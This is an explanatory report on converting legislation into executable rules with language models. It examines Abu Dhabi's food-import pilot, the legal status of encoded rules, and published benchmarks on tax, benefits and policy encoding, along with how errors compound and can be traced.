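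Jersey prefers a combination it calls an "AI sandwich", in which a language model extracts the facts from ordinary English, a logic program applies the rule, and the model then explains the result. The office tested this on one provision of the British Nationality Act with developers of L4, another programming language for law. The model extracted the facts very well. For example, it interpreted "Cayman" as the Cayman Islands, which L4 alone would not have done. The logic program was reliable whenever its input was correct.

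Most of the problems arose in the last step, because the models added their own claims about nationality law to the program's answer. These claims were often wrong, and a non-expert could not tell them apart from the program's answer. If MRG works this way, officials should see the rule's output separately from any explanation written by a model. This is only one small experiment, but the combination looks like the best fit for clause 12, which has two conditions that depend on paperwork, one that requires arithmetic, and an exception that needs a person to assess it.

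### What an encoder has to decide

Even the easy part of clause 12 contains choices that its drafter may never have considered. Suppose the yoghurt reaches the port on 21 March, with exactly 20 of its 40 days left, and an inspector opens the container the next morning. If "arrival" means the ship's arrival, the yoghurt passes. If it means presentation for inspection, the yoghurt has 19 days left and fails. But if shelf life runs from packing, and the factory packed the yoghurt on 3 March, the total shelf life is 38 days and 19 is enough. A human official might settle such points case by case, perhaps inconsistently, but someone has to choose one answer before software can run.

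The tax example has the same feature. Section 121 requires the seller to have owned and used the home for two years, and a US regulation counts a year as 365 days for this purpose. Catala has no built-in definition of a year, so the programmer has to write 730 days and take responsibility for that figure. The programmer also has to state that the periods of ownership and use need not overlap.

An encoder has to determine which requirements an exception applies to. "Accepts less" in clause 12 almost certainly refers to shelf life, so the exception overrides only (c). If an encoder carelessly applied it to the whole clause, an official's consent to a shorter shelf life would also excuse a missing health certificate.

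"May be released" is harder to encode because it is ambiguous. It could mean that an importer who meets the conditions is entitled to have the food released, or that the authority has the power to release it but can still refuse. The pseudocode keeps the ambiguity by calling its result "may_release", but any system that acts on the result must be built to follow one meaning or the other. Drafters know this problem well, and Jersey's office published a paper in 2025 on how to encode the word "may".

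Encoding a regulation also involves following its cross-references to other texts. Clause 12 does not define a health certificate. The definition might be in clause 3, in the emirate's food law or in a federal list of approved foreign authorities. If the federal government removed a country from that list, the effect of clause 12 would change without an amendment. An encoded version with its own copy of the list would continue to accept certificates from that country until somebody noticed.

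Software can find some of these links, but in Jersey's experience a search for defined terms produces many false matches and can miss related forms, such as "registration" where the law defines "register". Older laws are harder to link correctly because their drafters sometimes used a defined term in a different sense by mistake. Only a court can decide whether the definition applies in those cases.

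Dates need similar care. If the authority raises the minimum in clause 12(c) from half to two thirds on 1 January, yoghurt that arrives with 55% of its shelf life left passes in December and fails in January. But a consignment might arrive on 30 December and wait until 3 January for a decision. If the amendment has no transitional provision for such cases, somebody has to decide which date counts. An encoded rule should therefore include the dates on which it applies, and the government should keep old versions, because a dispute about an earlier shipment depends on the rule that applied at the time. The code will also be out of date after each amendment to the source text unless the government prepares the new code before the amendment takes effect.

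Jersey's office avoids much of this by concentrating on new laws, where drafters can still fix the logical gaps they find. Encoding existing law tends to expose mistakes that only a court or the legislature can correct. According to WAM, MRG translates existing policies and regulations, so DGE and ADAFSA have probably found such mistakes already. Neither has disclosed how it handles them.

### Arabic source text and translation

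The UAE's official language is Arabic, and its ordinary courts generally treat the Arabic text of a law as authoritative. English translations are common and often good, but they are only reading aids. Encoders who work from a translation rely on the translator's interpretation of the law as well as their own.

The usual Arabic term for shelf life is *muddat al-salahiya*, literally "period of validity", but *salahiya* can also refer to the validity of a certificate or to an official's legal powers. Clause 12 involves all three, since it covers the food's shelf life, the authority's power to accept less, and a certificate. A fluent reader would rarely confuse these meanings, but a model or a hurried translator might, especially in a long sentence. English code based on the mistake would still look sensible to an engineer who reads no Arabic.

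The safer method is to encode from the Arabic text, link each line of code to the Arabic clause, and have a lawyer who works in Arabic approve the code. Engineers can use an English version alongside the Arabic. The WAM and CairoScene texts do not specify which language MRG encodes from.

### Whether an encoded rule is law

If an encoded rule and its source text disagree, one of them has to prevail. Some early advocates of rules as code largely left open which one. The OECD's 2020 paper *Cracking the code* proposed that governments create an "official version" of their rules for machines, which could mean anything from an approved aid to a second binding text. Commenting on the paper, the legal scholar Jeffrey Barnes objected that no such project is credible unless it deals with statutory interpretation, including what interpretation implies for the status of the code.

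Making the code binding would let an importer run the rule before shipping and rely on the answer, and it would prevent officials from changing their interpretation afterwards. But if the code and the regulation had equal force, a programming error would become law. Most legislators could not read what they were enacting, and the courts would have less room to apply a rule sensibly to a case nobody had foreseen.

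In the 2021 New Zealand report *Legislation as Code*, Tom Barraclough, Hamish Fraser and Curtis Barnes argued against enacting code. They considered enacted code a risk to the country's constitutional arrangements, according to the New Zealand Law Foundation's summary, *Legislation should not be code, but law as code is the future* (2021). They also rejected the idea that programmers could avoid the problem by encoding only objective rules, because they thought every rule in ordinary language involves some interpretation. The dispute over "arrival" supports them because it concerns clause 12(c), which looks about as objective as a rule can be.

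The three did not oppose encoding itself, and recommended drafting two pieces of New Zealand legislation in code, the Resource Management Act and a law on internet filtering. These positions are compatible if the code is a model of the law that people can test and criticise, and parliament still enacts the words. Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future* reported their hope that government, universities, companies and civil society would build such models together in the open, so that people could assess whether a system was lawful before anyone used it.

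Official opinion has since moved in the same direction. In its 2026 consultation, the OECD wants states to authorise encoded law and share it as public infrastructure, but it would keep the legal text as the only binding source. Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office also expects code to have a lesser status than the text, with courts deciding what the law means. It compares the code to a law's explanatory notes, which carry some weight and which a court may admit as evidence.

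Jersey's office would also separate the code into layers. The drafting office would publish a basic version containing only the logic explicit in the law's text. The department that administers the law could add its own interpretations, though a court might disagree with them, and private firms could build on both for their clients. MRG seems to belong in the middle layer, because ADAFSA needs working answers to questions such as what "arrival" means, and those answers are the authority's interpretation of the regulation. Jersey suggests that a department might publish the basis for its system. Abu Dhabi has not published its encoded rules, so importers cannot yet see which interpretations they contain.

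Abu Dhabi has not announced any law that gives encoded rules legal force either, so the source text presumably prevails when the code conflicts with it. The remedy depends on the cause of the conflict. If the encoder misread clause 12, ADAFSA should correct the code and look for other consignments that the same error affected. Encoding makes that search easier, because software can run the corrected rule on every stored case. If the code is faithful but the regulation has a gap, the body that issued the regulation has to amend it, because a programmer has no authority to fill the gap. If both interpretations are reasonable, a court may have to choose between them.

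But someone has to notice the disagreement first. The Conversation's *Rules as Code will let computers apply laws and regulations* asked how anyone would identify a mistaken interpretation in such a tool, and who would be liable for it. A wrong line of code affects every importer in the same situation, rather than only the cases one official handles, and the error can look like settled practice because it is applied consistently.

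## How well language models turn legal text into rules

The best language models now convert clearly written rules into working code with few or no errors if they can test the code on worked examples. They do worse with scattered exceptions and cross-references, which are common in regulations. Most of the evidence comes from American tax law, American benefits rules and company policies in English, so it gives only a rough idea of how well MRG converts Abu Dhabi's food rules, especially if the encoders work from Arabic.

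### The conversion pipeline

Abu Dhabi has not described how it converts its rules, but published systems mostly follow some version of these steps:

1. Software divides the source text into clauses and keeps each clause's number, because a model copes better with a page than with a whole manual.
2. A model lists the definitions, conditions, limits and exceptions in each clause. In the invented import rule, these would include the minimum shelf life and the authority's power to accept less.
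3. The model drafts a rule from those parts in the chosen rule language.
4. The software attaches the clause number to the rule, so that a reviewer can compare the two.
5. Engineers run the draft rules on cases with known answers. If an answer is wrong, the model or a programmer corrects the rule and runs the cases again.
6. A lawyer compares the rules with the source text, settles ambiguities and approves the result.

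*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a late 2025 paper by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, gives a detailed account of such a pipeline, a commercial service called Automated Reasoning checks. When the software joins the clauses back together, it has to reconcile their terms, because one passage may say "traveller" where another says "passenger". It compares the descriptions of all the variables and merges those with nearly the same meaning, though a wrong merge would turn two legal concepts into one. It also renames variables that share a name but mean different things.

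The service converted one 274-page document into 1,467 rules. At two minutes per rule, a lawyer would need about 49 hours to read them all once, so the final approval could easily cost more than the rest of the pipeline.

### Three ways to use the model

The simplest design skips most of the pipeline by having a model reread the regulation for each application and report whether the application complies. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) calls this "policy-as-prompt" and describes it as the dominant approach when a model judges cases against written criteria. When a rule changes, only the text needs replacing.

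In the "policy-as-code" design, a model writes the rules once and ordinary software runs them. *ATA* (2025), for example, converts each set of terms and conditions once, and an expert can then correct the result. A model may still have to extract the facts from an applicant's documents, so answers can vary a little.

A more elaborate design adds a logic solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The solver can detect rules that contradict each other, generate unusual test cases, and check whether an answer follows from the rules.

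An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get a 40% discount, any discount carries a $10 fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of value, but using them caps the discount at 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to enter in the low season. It is, because although the price without credits is $35.75, a senior who buys 15 credits pays $35.34 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted "no" as the answer, while the solver disproved it by finding the cheaper option with credits.

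| Design | Consistency | Flexibility | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads the text for each case | Answers can vary between runs and between model versions | Copes with wording and paperwork that nobody foresaw | Low at first, then a model call for every case |
| A model writes rules and software runs them | The same facts always give the same answer | Covers only the situations in the rules | High at first for testing and review, then very low |
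| A model writes rules and a solver checks them | The same facts give the same answer, and contradictions show up | Covers only the situations in the rules, and refers many cases to a person | High at first; each check in Amazon's service takes 5–15 seconds on average and several model calls |

Like Catala's proof, a solver's guarantee does not cover the translation of the law. *VeriCoT* (2025), which describes a similar checker for a model's reasoning, acknowledges that the solver may be working from statements the model mistranslated.

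### Benefits rules in American states

The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes four experiments by teams at Georgetown University, including its Beeck Center. The teams worked with the rules for SNAP, which helps people buy food, and Medicaid, which provides health coverage to people on low incomes. Most of the work used GPT-4o, which is now well out of date, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the scores.

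In the experiment closest to MRG, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Relying on its training alone, it got none of the income or asset limits right, but it did much better on rules that are the same nationwide, such as those on citizenship. When it was given relevant passages from the official manuals, it filled in nearly every value correctly.

One of the few exceptions was Georgia's certification period, which is how long a household's approval lasts. The teams' database lacked the relevant passage, and GPT-4o supplied a wrong value instead of leaving the space blank.

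The template helped a good deal because people had already decided which rules to look for. When the teams asked GPT-4o to identify the rules, the results changed with the wording of the request. In a separate test, GPT-4o summarised eligibility criteria from the manuals. For SNAP in Georgia, 74% of its answers scored at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy, but only 11% scored that well for completeness. In Michigan, none scored that well for completeness. The two people who graded the answers were not experts in state policy, but the gap is too large for their lack of expertise to explain much of it. Omissions are particularly hard for reviewers to catch because they have to go back to the manual to find what is missing.

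In the last experiment, the teams asked GPT-4o for working code to determine whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia has to register for work. They tried a short prompt, a detailed prompt, and a sequence in which GPT-4o summarised the policy, wrote pseudocode, and then wrote the program. The detailed prompt worked best. However, the teams had no test cases from policy experts, so they judged the code largely by inspection. When a program was wrong, they often could not tell whether GPT-4o had misread the policy or had understood it but written bad code.

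### Tax law and the SARA dataset

Tax law is easier to test because a calculation has one right answer. The standard dataset, SARA, dates from 2020. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) describes it as nine sections of the US tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and 376 invented cases. People translated every section and case into the logic language Prolog by hand. *OpenExempt* (2026) points out that translating by hand produces only a small, fixed set of problems.

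Scores on SARA are now high. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, gave models the statutes and asked them either whether a statement about a case was true or how much tax a person owed. Gemini 3 Pro got 95% of the true-or-false questions right, and GPT-5.1 calculated the exact tax in 82% of cases. GPT-4o calculated it in only 10% of cases, but reached 82% when it translated the facts of each case into Prolog and left the calculation to the human-written rules.

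The high scores partly reflect memory. Kordjamshidi and colleagues tested whether models could pick out SARA's original wording from close paraphrases, and estimated that Gemini 3 Pro recognised at least 90% of it. They then changed the numbers in the statutes and the cases. On true-or-false questions that involve calculation, GPT-5's score fell from 98% to 73% when it answered directly, but stayed at 95% when it used Prolog. Some of the fall may be due to the false statements in the new cases, which missed the correct tax by only 1–5% and were hard to reject without exact arithmetic. Memorised rules are still a concern for regulators, because a model that has learned an old limit might apply it after an amendment.

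Gemini 3 Pro did worse with Prolog on questions about concepts, such as whether someone counts as a dependent, scoring 80% through Prolog and 92% when it answered directly. A model that reads ordinary language can use context that a fixed set of logical facts leaves out.

In those experiments, people wrote the rules. Jurayj and colleagues also had models write them, and Kordjamshidi and colleagues reproduce the results. When GPT-5 answered 100 tax calculations directly, it got 76 right and 24 wrong. When it encoded both the statutes and the cases, it got 53 right and 13 wrong, and the system gave no answer to the other 34 because the code failed a check. With human-written rules, 50 were right and 2 were wrong. Encoding the statutes therefore seems to have caused most of the wrong answers that the checks missed.

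### Current models on tax forms

Newer models are much better at encoding, at least when the source text is clear. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models convert American tax forms and their official instructions into code. The model wrote one small function for each cell of a form. The system ran the functions on example returns with a known value for every cell, and the model rewrote any function that produced a wrong value. The researchers then froze the code and ran it on returns that accountants had written separately and the model had never seen.

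They compared this method with letting the model answer directly, having it write the code once, and having it debug the program as a whole. The percentages below are the share of tax year 2025 returns with every cell correct.

| Model | Answers directly, with web search | Writes the code once | Debugs the whole program | Repairs individual cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
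| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (medium effort) | not tested | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |

The direct answers and the code may not have been scored on the same returns. The paper reports 51 returns, but its percentages fit 50 for the direct answers and 40 for the code. Even so, the advantage of tested code is too large to be explained by which returns happened to be used. Claude Opus 5.5's untested code did worse than its direct answers, so much of the benefit comes from testing.

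Tax forms are also close to an ideal case. The tax authority writes them for ordinary people, in small numbered steps, and each year's instructions already include the latest amendments. Han and colleagues chose forms over statutes partly because forms need much less legal interpretation. A food regulation probably falls between a tax form and a statute. A table of temperature limits should convert about as easily as a tax form, but a general duty to import only safe food would be harder to convert.

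The models may also have seen a lot of American tax software in training. Claude Opus 5.5's first attempt got 92% of returns right for tax year 2024 but only 52.5% for 2025, possibly because more material about the 2024 forms was available when Anthropic trained it. Abu Dhabi's food rules are presumably much rarer in training data than material about either year's tax forms.

### Results with a logic solver

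An and colleagues tested their service three times on each of 563 answers to questions about policy documents. The service converted the documents into rules without human correction, then had to approve only the answers that followed from those rules. Three separate model calls translated each answer into logic, and the service approved it only if all three translations agreed.

The solver-based system wrongly approved just 10 answers in 1,689 decisions, a reported "soundness" of 99.4%, but it approved only 169 of the 1,131 correct answers, or 15%. Soundness is the share of *all* decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. An official who sees an approval needs to know how often approvals are wrong, which was 10 in 179 on this test, or about 6%. When three language-model judges had to agree, without a solver, about 8% of their approvals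 were wrong, and they approved twice as many correct answers. On this test, the solver made approvals somewhat more reliable but left many more correct answers to be referred.

The researchers defend the trade-off by arguing that a wrong approval is far worse than a referral in a regulated industry. That is reasonable for food safety too, but officials would not save much time if the system referred most of the good applications to them.

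### Recurring errors

Missed exceptions are among the most common mistakes. An and colleagues used software to convert an airline's refund policy into rules. The policy begins with a broad rule that passengers who do not travel on a flight that operated get no refund. Much later, it lists special cases that do qualify, such as passengers the airline did not allow to board. The software encoded the broad rule and the special case as two separate rules, without recording that one overrides the other. The solver then classified a correct answer about a passenger who was refused boarding as impossible.

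A model may also output a made-up threshold when the real one is missing, as GPT-4o did with Georgia's certification period. Such errors are dangerous because a made-up number can look plausible.

Models sometimes apply a real rule to the wrong people. When asked who is eligible for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o listed an age of 53 to 59 as the first requirement, apparently taken from a passage about a work programme. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to read the surrounding text to see whom the age range covered. A link to the source would not have been enough, since the range does appear in the manual.

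The pipeline can lose cross-references when it processes a document in pieces, or when part of the rule is somewhere else. The Texas Medicaid handbook, for example, keeps its sections on income and resources on a separate web page, so software that converted only the main document would have no income limit to encode. An and colleagues also list tables, cross-references and unstated assumptions among the things that are hard to convert without human help.

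Almost any model would fail on some documents. The Georgetown teams found scanned pages in California's Medicaid plan with revoked policy crossed out in pen. Software that extracts the text but ignores the pen marks would encode rules that no longer apply. Cleaning up the source text may help MRG as much as choosing a better model.

### How small errors add up

A model that encodes almost every clause correctly will still often produce a rulebook with errors. If it encodes each clause correctly 99% of the time, and errors in different clauses are independent, the chance that every clause is correct is about 82% for 20 clauses (0.99^20) and about 37% for 100 clauses.

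The effect of the remaining 18% chance of error across 20 clauses depends on the system's design. If a model reads all 20 clauses again for every application, about 18% of applications will involve at least one error, and nobody can predict which. If it encodes the clauses once, there is an 18% chance that the rulebook contains an error, which would affect every application that depends on the faulty clause. A single correction to the rulebook would fix the error for everyone.

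Real errors are not independent. GPT-5.5's first attempt at the 2024 tax forms got 91% of cells right but only 29% of complete returns. If its errors had been independent, only about 1% of returns with 50 cells would have been fully correct, so the errors were evidently concentrated in certain cells. Even after repair, one mistake in the line that calculates a refund made every return with a refund due wrong, and only 35% of returns were right. A wrong definition of "arrival" could have a similar effect on import rules, because many clauses might depend on it.

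### Test cases and human review

If testing and review together catch four out of five faulty clauses, accuracy per clause rises from 99% to 99.8%, and the chance that all 20 clauses are correct rises from 82% to 96%. The four-in-five rate is an assumption, and the actual rate depends on the test cases and the reviewers.

Human review improved the results for Amazon's airline policy. Before review, the service approved 11 correct answers and 2 wrong ones in a set of 62. After people had worked on the rules for several hours, it approved 20 correct answers and no wrong ones. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the reviewers had used some of the same test cases while correcting the rules. They also had to resolve questions that the policy left open, such as whether a passenger delayed by five hours could travel anyway and still claim a refund. ADAFSA's lawyers would have to do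 the same for terms such as "arrival".

Test cases can only reveal errors in the parts of the code they run. In Han and colleagues' work, the example returns used nearly all the cells but only 44% of the branches, the alternative paths a program can take. Exceptions create extra branches, so a test set for import rules needs cases in which each exception applies, as well as values just above and below every limit.

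Even if all 51 randomly chosen tax returns in a test are correct, the true failure rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence. The expected answers used in testing can also be wrong. Han and colleagues compared 50 of Claude Opus 5.5's functions with reference code and proved that 43 were equivalent. The model had made errors in six of the other seven, but in the seventh the error was in the reference code, which gave some widowed taxpayers a benefit of $400,000 instead of $200,000.

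Reviewers who do not program need a readable version of the rules. Amazon's service produces one from fixed "if … then" templates, because a language model might introduce new mistakes when explaining the rules. A lawyer can then compare each sentence with the legal clause it came from, but problems caused by interactions between rules are still hard to spot by reading.

### Regression testing and new model versions

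A correction can break something that used to work, so programmers rerun their old tests after every change, a practice called *regression testing*. *SCOPE* (2026), a system for turning written policies into programs, builds this into its repair step. It shows the model both the failures and the correct results, and instructs it to check that a proposed fix would not reverse any of the correct ones.

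The precaution is necessary even with very good models. GPT-6's first version of the 2024 tax code got every return right, but the version it debugged as a whole got only 86% right. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 92% to 76% in the same way.

A new model version can have similar effects. In Kordjamshidi and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 calculated the exact tax in 73% of cases when it answered directly, compared with 82% for GPT-5.1. When the models translated cases into Prolog, GPT-5.2 did better, scoring 88% to GPT-5.1's 83%. A government could not have predicted both results from the version number or from a general benchmark.

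How much retesting a new model version requires depends on MRG's design. If a model reads the regulations for each application, DGE would have to run the full set of test cases before switching to the new version. If ordinary software runs approved rules, those rules stay the same when the model changes, and DGE would mainly have to retest how the new model extracts facts from documents. It would also need to test the model before using it to encode further regulations.

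Abu Dhabi does not appear to have published any accuracy test of its conversion. CairoScene's report on the launch includes no error rate. ADAFSA could produce one fairly easily, using its years of past import decisions as test cases. Experts would first have to check a sample of those decisions, because officials will have made some mistakes.

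## How an application is checked in the food-import pilot

The food-import pilot at ADAFSA was already in production when Abu Dhabi announced it, but neither WAM's text in Gulf News nor CairoScene gives the number of applications, the products covered or where in the import process the system runs. More is public about the import process itself, and that process limits what any such system can check.

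### The ordinary import process

Food importers deal with ADAFSA through the Advanced Trade and Logistics Platform (ATLP), an online trade gateway. The Gulf Indians' *Abu Dhabi inspects 1.5 million tons of imported food* lists seven ADAFSA services on the platform, including company registration, product registration, import applications, inspection requests and customs clearance.

Much of the checking happens before a shipment leaves the factory. UAE health authorities require label approval and product registration in advance, according to the US International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide*. The agency encourages American suppliers to get labels approved through their local importers, particularly for products new to the market.

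Each shipment then needs its own papers. To release a food shipment, Sharjah Municipality, in a neighbouring emirate, asks for an import permit, a customs declaration, a commercial licence, a list of contents, and health, origin and halal certificates. It may ask for other certificates depending on the goods and the country. ADAFSA's list is probably similar.

When the food arrives, inspectors look at its condition and send anything suspicious to a laboratory, according to Curly Tales' *ADAFSA inspects 1.5 million tons of imported food*. Saudi border inspections distinguish between documentary and identity checks, according to the Saudi Food and Drug Authority's *Executive Management* page. A documentary check establishes whether the certificates are there and complete. An identity check, in import control generally, compares the goods with their papers. Software can do most of a documentary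 check, but somebody has to open the container to see whether it holds the cheese on the packing list.

| Step | What somebody checks | Can software do it from documents? |
|---|---|---|
| Company registration | Licence and company details | Yes |
| Product registration and label approval | Ingredients, dates and wording | Mostly, though some claims on a label need judgement |
| Import application | Certificates, dates and quantities | Yes, for most conditions |
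| Inspection | The food's condition and its match with the papers | No |
| Laboratory test, if needed | Bacteria, residues or additives | Only the comparison of a result with a limit |
| Customs clearance and release | Duties and the outcome of earlier steps | Mostly |

The pilot is most likely used for the import application, which involves a lot of routine paperwork. WAM also describes MRG as helping with permits and certificates.

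For some products, ADAFSA already checks only the documents and skips physical inspection and sampling. The Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Abu Dhabi Agriculture and Food Safety Authority launches Golden Food Product List* describes this fast track, which is open to products that have met the standards in five consecutive shipments. The importer must attach an approved health certificate from the country of origin and submit the import request through ATLP at least 24 hours before arrival. ADAFSA then checks the documents in advance. A product comes off the list after a violation or a food alert.

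These criteria would be easy to encode, since a program can count five shipments and measure 24 hours. But a mistake in a document check matters more here than elsewhere, because no one inspects the food afterwards.

### Federal and Gulf rules

Imported food also has to meet rules from outside the emirate. The federal food safety law applies in Abu Dhabi, and *UAE revolutionises industrial transactions with AI* (Rasheed, 2026) lists conformity and halal certificates among the services of the federal Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology. The standards organisation of the Gulf Cooperation Council, a bloc of six Arab states, writes common rules on matters such as labelling and shelf life. These generally bind importers once the UAE adopts them.

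Exporting countries have to keep track of these rules. *United Arab Emirates OMAR*, the New Zealand Ministry for Primary Industries' page of requirements for exports to the UAE, includes notices on halal certification and on maximum shelf-life labelling for meat. In *FAIRS Country Report Annual*, a US Department of Agriculture guide to the UAE's food import rules, Hamza (2025) advises American suppliers to check with local importers, before shipping, how the requirements apply to their products. If exporters need that advice even with a written guide, importers and officials probably follow some practices that aren't written down, and ADAFSA's staff would have to explain them to whoever encodes the rules.

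A single application can therefore depend on three sets of rules that change on different dates, so the system should word its results specifically. An official can check a result such as "Meets clause 12 of the food regulation". "Complies" would be a much broader claim because it also covers the federal and Gulf rules.

### One assessment in order

Abu Dhabi has not published the pilot's internal steps, so the example below follows a sequence common in systems that combine a language model with encoded rules. It uses the invented clause 12, which requires a registered importer, a health certificate and at least half the shelf life remaining on arrival, unless the authority accepts less for good reason. The shipment is chilled cheese made on 1 October with a shelf life of 90 days, so it expires on 30 December.

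1. The importer submits an application with a photograph of the label, the health certificate, the packing list and the shipping papers. The system sorts the files and notes which ones are missing.
2. A language model extracts the facts that the rules need, such as the production date, the expiry date, the batch number and the country of origin. It records where in the documents it found each one.
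3. Software selects the rules. Clause 12 applies because the cheese is chilled food, while the 4°C limit in clause 7 covers only poultry. The arrival date determines which version of clause 12 to use.
4. Software tests the conditions one at a time, looking up the importer on the register for 12(a), matching the certificate to the consignment for 12(b) and doing the arithmetic for 12(c).
5. The system produces a result for each condition, with the clause number and the facts it used.
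6. An official receives the assessment, along with any question that the software could not answer, and makes the decision.

| Shipment | 12(a) Importer | 12(b) Certificate | 12(c) Shelf life | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives 10 November | Registered | Present | 50 of 90 days left (56%) | Meets clause 12 |
| Arrives 20 November | Registered | Present | 40 of 90 days left (44%) | Fails 12(c) unless the exception applies |
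| Arrives 10 November, no certificate in the file | Registered | Missing | 50 of 90 days left (56%) | Incomplete, goes back to the importer |

The second shipment should not be rejected automatically, because the software has not yet determined whether there is a good reason for the short shelf life. If the importer has sent a letter explaining that a storm delayed the ship, the system can attach it to the assessment. CairoScene reports that people will continue to judge complex cases, and this cheese shipment would presumably be one.

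The application for the third shipment goes back to the importer without a failure under 12(b), because the importer may not have uploaded the certificate yet. Catching such gaps may be one of the pilot's more useful functions, because an importer who hears about a missing certificate within minutes might supply it before the ship docks.

A late shipment can make the result wrong even when the model has read the papers correctly and the rule is right. The Golden List requires importers to apply in advance, so they can give only an expected arrival date. To pass, this cheese must arrive by 15 November, when it will have exactly 45 days left. If the ship is due on 10 November, the cheese passes, but if the ship then docks on the 20th, that result is wrong. The system has to test 12(c) again with the actual date, so it needs a connection to port or customs records as well as the importer's documents.

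### How traceability works

An official needs a link from each fact to the document it came from, as well as the link from each finding to its clause. Neither WAM nor CairoScene mentions a link from facts to documents. Without it, an official who reads "40 of 90 days left, fails 12(c)" can confirm that clause 12(c) requires half the days to be left, but has to search the papers to check whether 1 October is the right production date.

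A full record of the 20 November case might look like this:

```
finding         12(c) not met
clause          food regulation, 12(c), version in force on 20 November
test            remaining life 40 days, minimum 45 days
facts           production date   1 October     label photograph
                expiry date       30 December   label photograph
                arrival date      20 November   port record
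open question   12, exception to (c): has the authority accepted less?
versions        rule set 14, model version, time of assessment
```

Ordinary software can produce most of this record, because the values in it are those the software used in the test. The version numbers let ADAFSA rerun the case if the importer complains months later.

Traceability is weakest for rules that the system never applied. If the model mistakes the chilled cheese for a processed cheese that keeps without refrigeration, the software does not select clause 12, and the assessment contains no finding about shelf life, even if every other finding links to the correct clause. To make such mistakes visible, the assessment should also show how the system classified the product and which groups of rules it left out as a result.

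### Errors in reading and errors in rules

Suppose the dairy is American and prints the production date as 10/01/2026, meaning 1 October. A model that parses the day first will read it as 10 January. The expiry date is still 30 December, so the total shelf life appears to be 354 days. When the cheese arrives on 10 November, the 50 days remaining are 14% of that, so a good shipment fails the check.

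Two simple checks would catch this error. The expiry date on the same label, 12/30/2026, is valid only if the month comes first. And if the product's registration gives a shelf life of 90 days, a shelf life of 354 days cannot be right.

If the model reads every date correctly but the encoder wrote "more than half" instead of "at least half", every chilled product that arrives with exactly half its shelf life left will fail, including the cheese that arrives on 15 November. Checking the label won't reveal the error, because the error is in the encoded rule.

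Reading errors and rule errors need different repairs. After a reading error, an official corrects the fact and reruns the application, and perhaps checks other shipments from the same factory, since its labels will all use the same format. After a rule error, somebody has to correct the code and rerun every case that depended on that rule. ADAFSA can test the rules with worked cases, but to test reading it needs real documents with the correct facts written beside them. A single accuracy figure would combine both kinds of error and leave engineers with little idea of what to fix.

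If a certificate's fields arrive as data, a model doesn't have to read them or decipher a stamp on a scanned page. New Zealand's ministry lists a June 2024 notice on paperless certification for the UAE, which suggests that some New Zealand certificates can now arrive electronically.

Some errors fall outside both groups. The same page lists a notice on revoking and replacing certificates. The model could correctly read a revoked or well-forged certificate and the software could apply 12(b) as written, but the shipment would still wrongly pass unless the system checked with the issuing country that the certificate was valid.

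### The claim of "days to minutes"

CairoScene reported forecasts that checking an application would take minutes instead of "days of manual review" and that the system could work "around the clock". It gave no measured review times from before or during the pilot, and did not say how many cases the time estimate was based on.

It is also unclear whether the system would reduce officials' working time or importers' waiting time. "Days of manual review" probably refers to the wait, since few officials can spend days reading one set of shipping papers. If a file waits two days in a queue and then takes an official half an hour to review, a system that assesses it in three minutes saves up to half an hour of work. It saves the two days only if an official then acts on the assessment promptly.

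Running "around the clock" has the same limitation. The software can assess an application at 2 a.m., but if an official makes the final decision, approval has to wait until one is on duty. To approve applications overnight, ADAFSA would have to staff the night shift or approve some applications without a person reviewing each one. The second option would be hard to reconcile with the official account of the initiative.

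The benefit to importers also depends on which step was delaying the food. Under the Golden List, the request has to reach ADAFSA at least 24 hours before the shipment does. If officials already finish the document check within that day, doing it in minutes saves staff time but doesn't get the food to shops sooner. A shipment that needs a laboratory test for bacteria may wait days for the result, however fast the paperwork is. The shipments that would benefit most are those that need no physical check but now arrive before officials have read their documents. Abu Dhabi has not published how many of these there are.

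Other UAE bodies have announced very similar plans. *Dubai to cut building permit processing times from days to minutes* (Saseendran, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Dubai Municipality planned to issue permits for some buildings automatically, in three phases.

The federal Ministry of Industry and Advanced Technology has provided the closest thing to a measured result. According to Rasheed, the ministry cut the time for some industrial transactions from five days to five minutes, and the time to prepare a customs exemption application from 15 minutes to one. It also reported saving its employees 14,600 working hours a year. The ministry tested the services with 12 of the country's largest factories before deploying them more widely.

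These figures make "days to minutes" believable for at least some government services, but they don't show how much of the gain came from AI. The ministry also linked 15 services and removed 275 fields that investors used to fill in, and a simpler form is faster even without AI. It's unclear how many transactions take five minutes, since the claim covers only "some" of them. The figure of 14,600 hours looks like an estimate because it equals exactly 40 hours a day for 365 days. The ministry's list of improvements doesn't include an error rate, so the faster checks could be more or less accurate than the old ones.

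### An illustrative error count

Errors take more care to measure than speed. As an example with invented numbers, suppose ADAFSA receives 10,000 applications, 500 of which break a rule, and the system wrongly assesses 2% of those 500 and 2% of the rest.

| | Breaks a rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 490 | 190 | 680 |
| System passes it | 10 | 9,310 | 9,320 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

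The system is 98% accurate on 10,000 applications, but a program that passed all of them would be 95% accurate, since only 500 break a rule. The system misses 10 bad applications and wrongly flags 190 good ones. About 28% of its flags are wrong because good applications are so much more common than bad ones. If only 100 of the 10,000 broke a rule, two thirds of the flags would be wrong at the same error rate.

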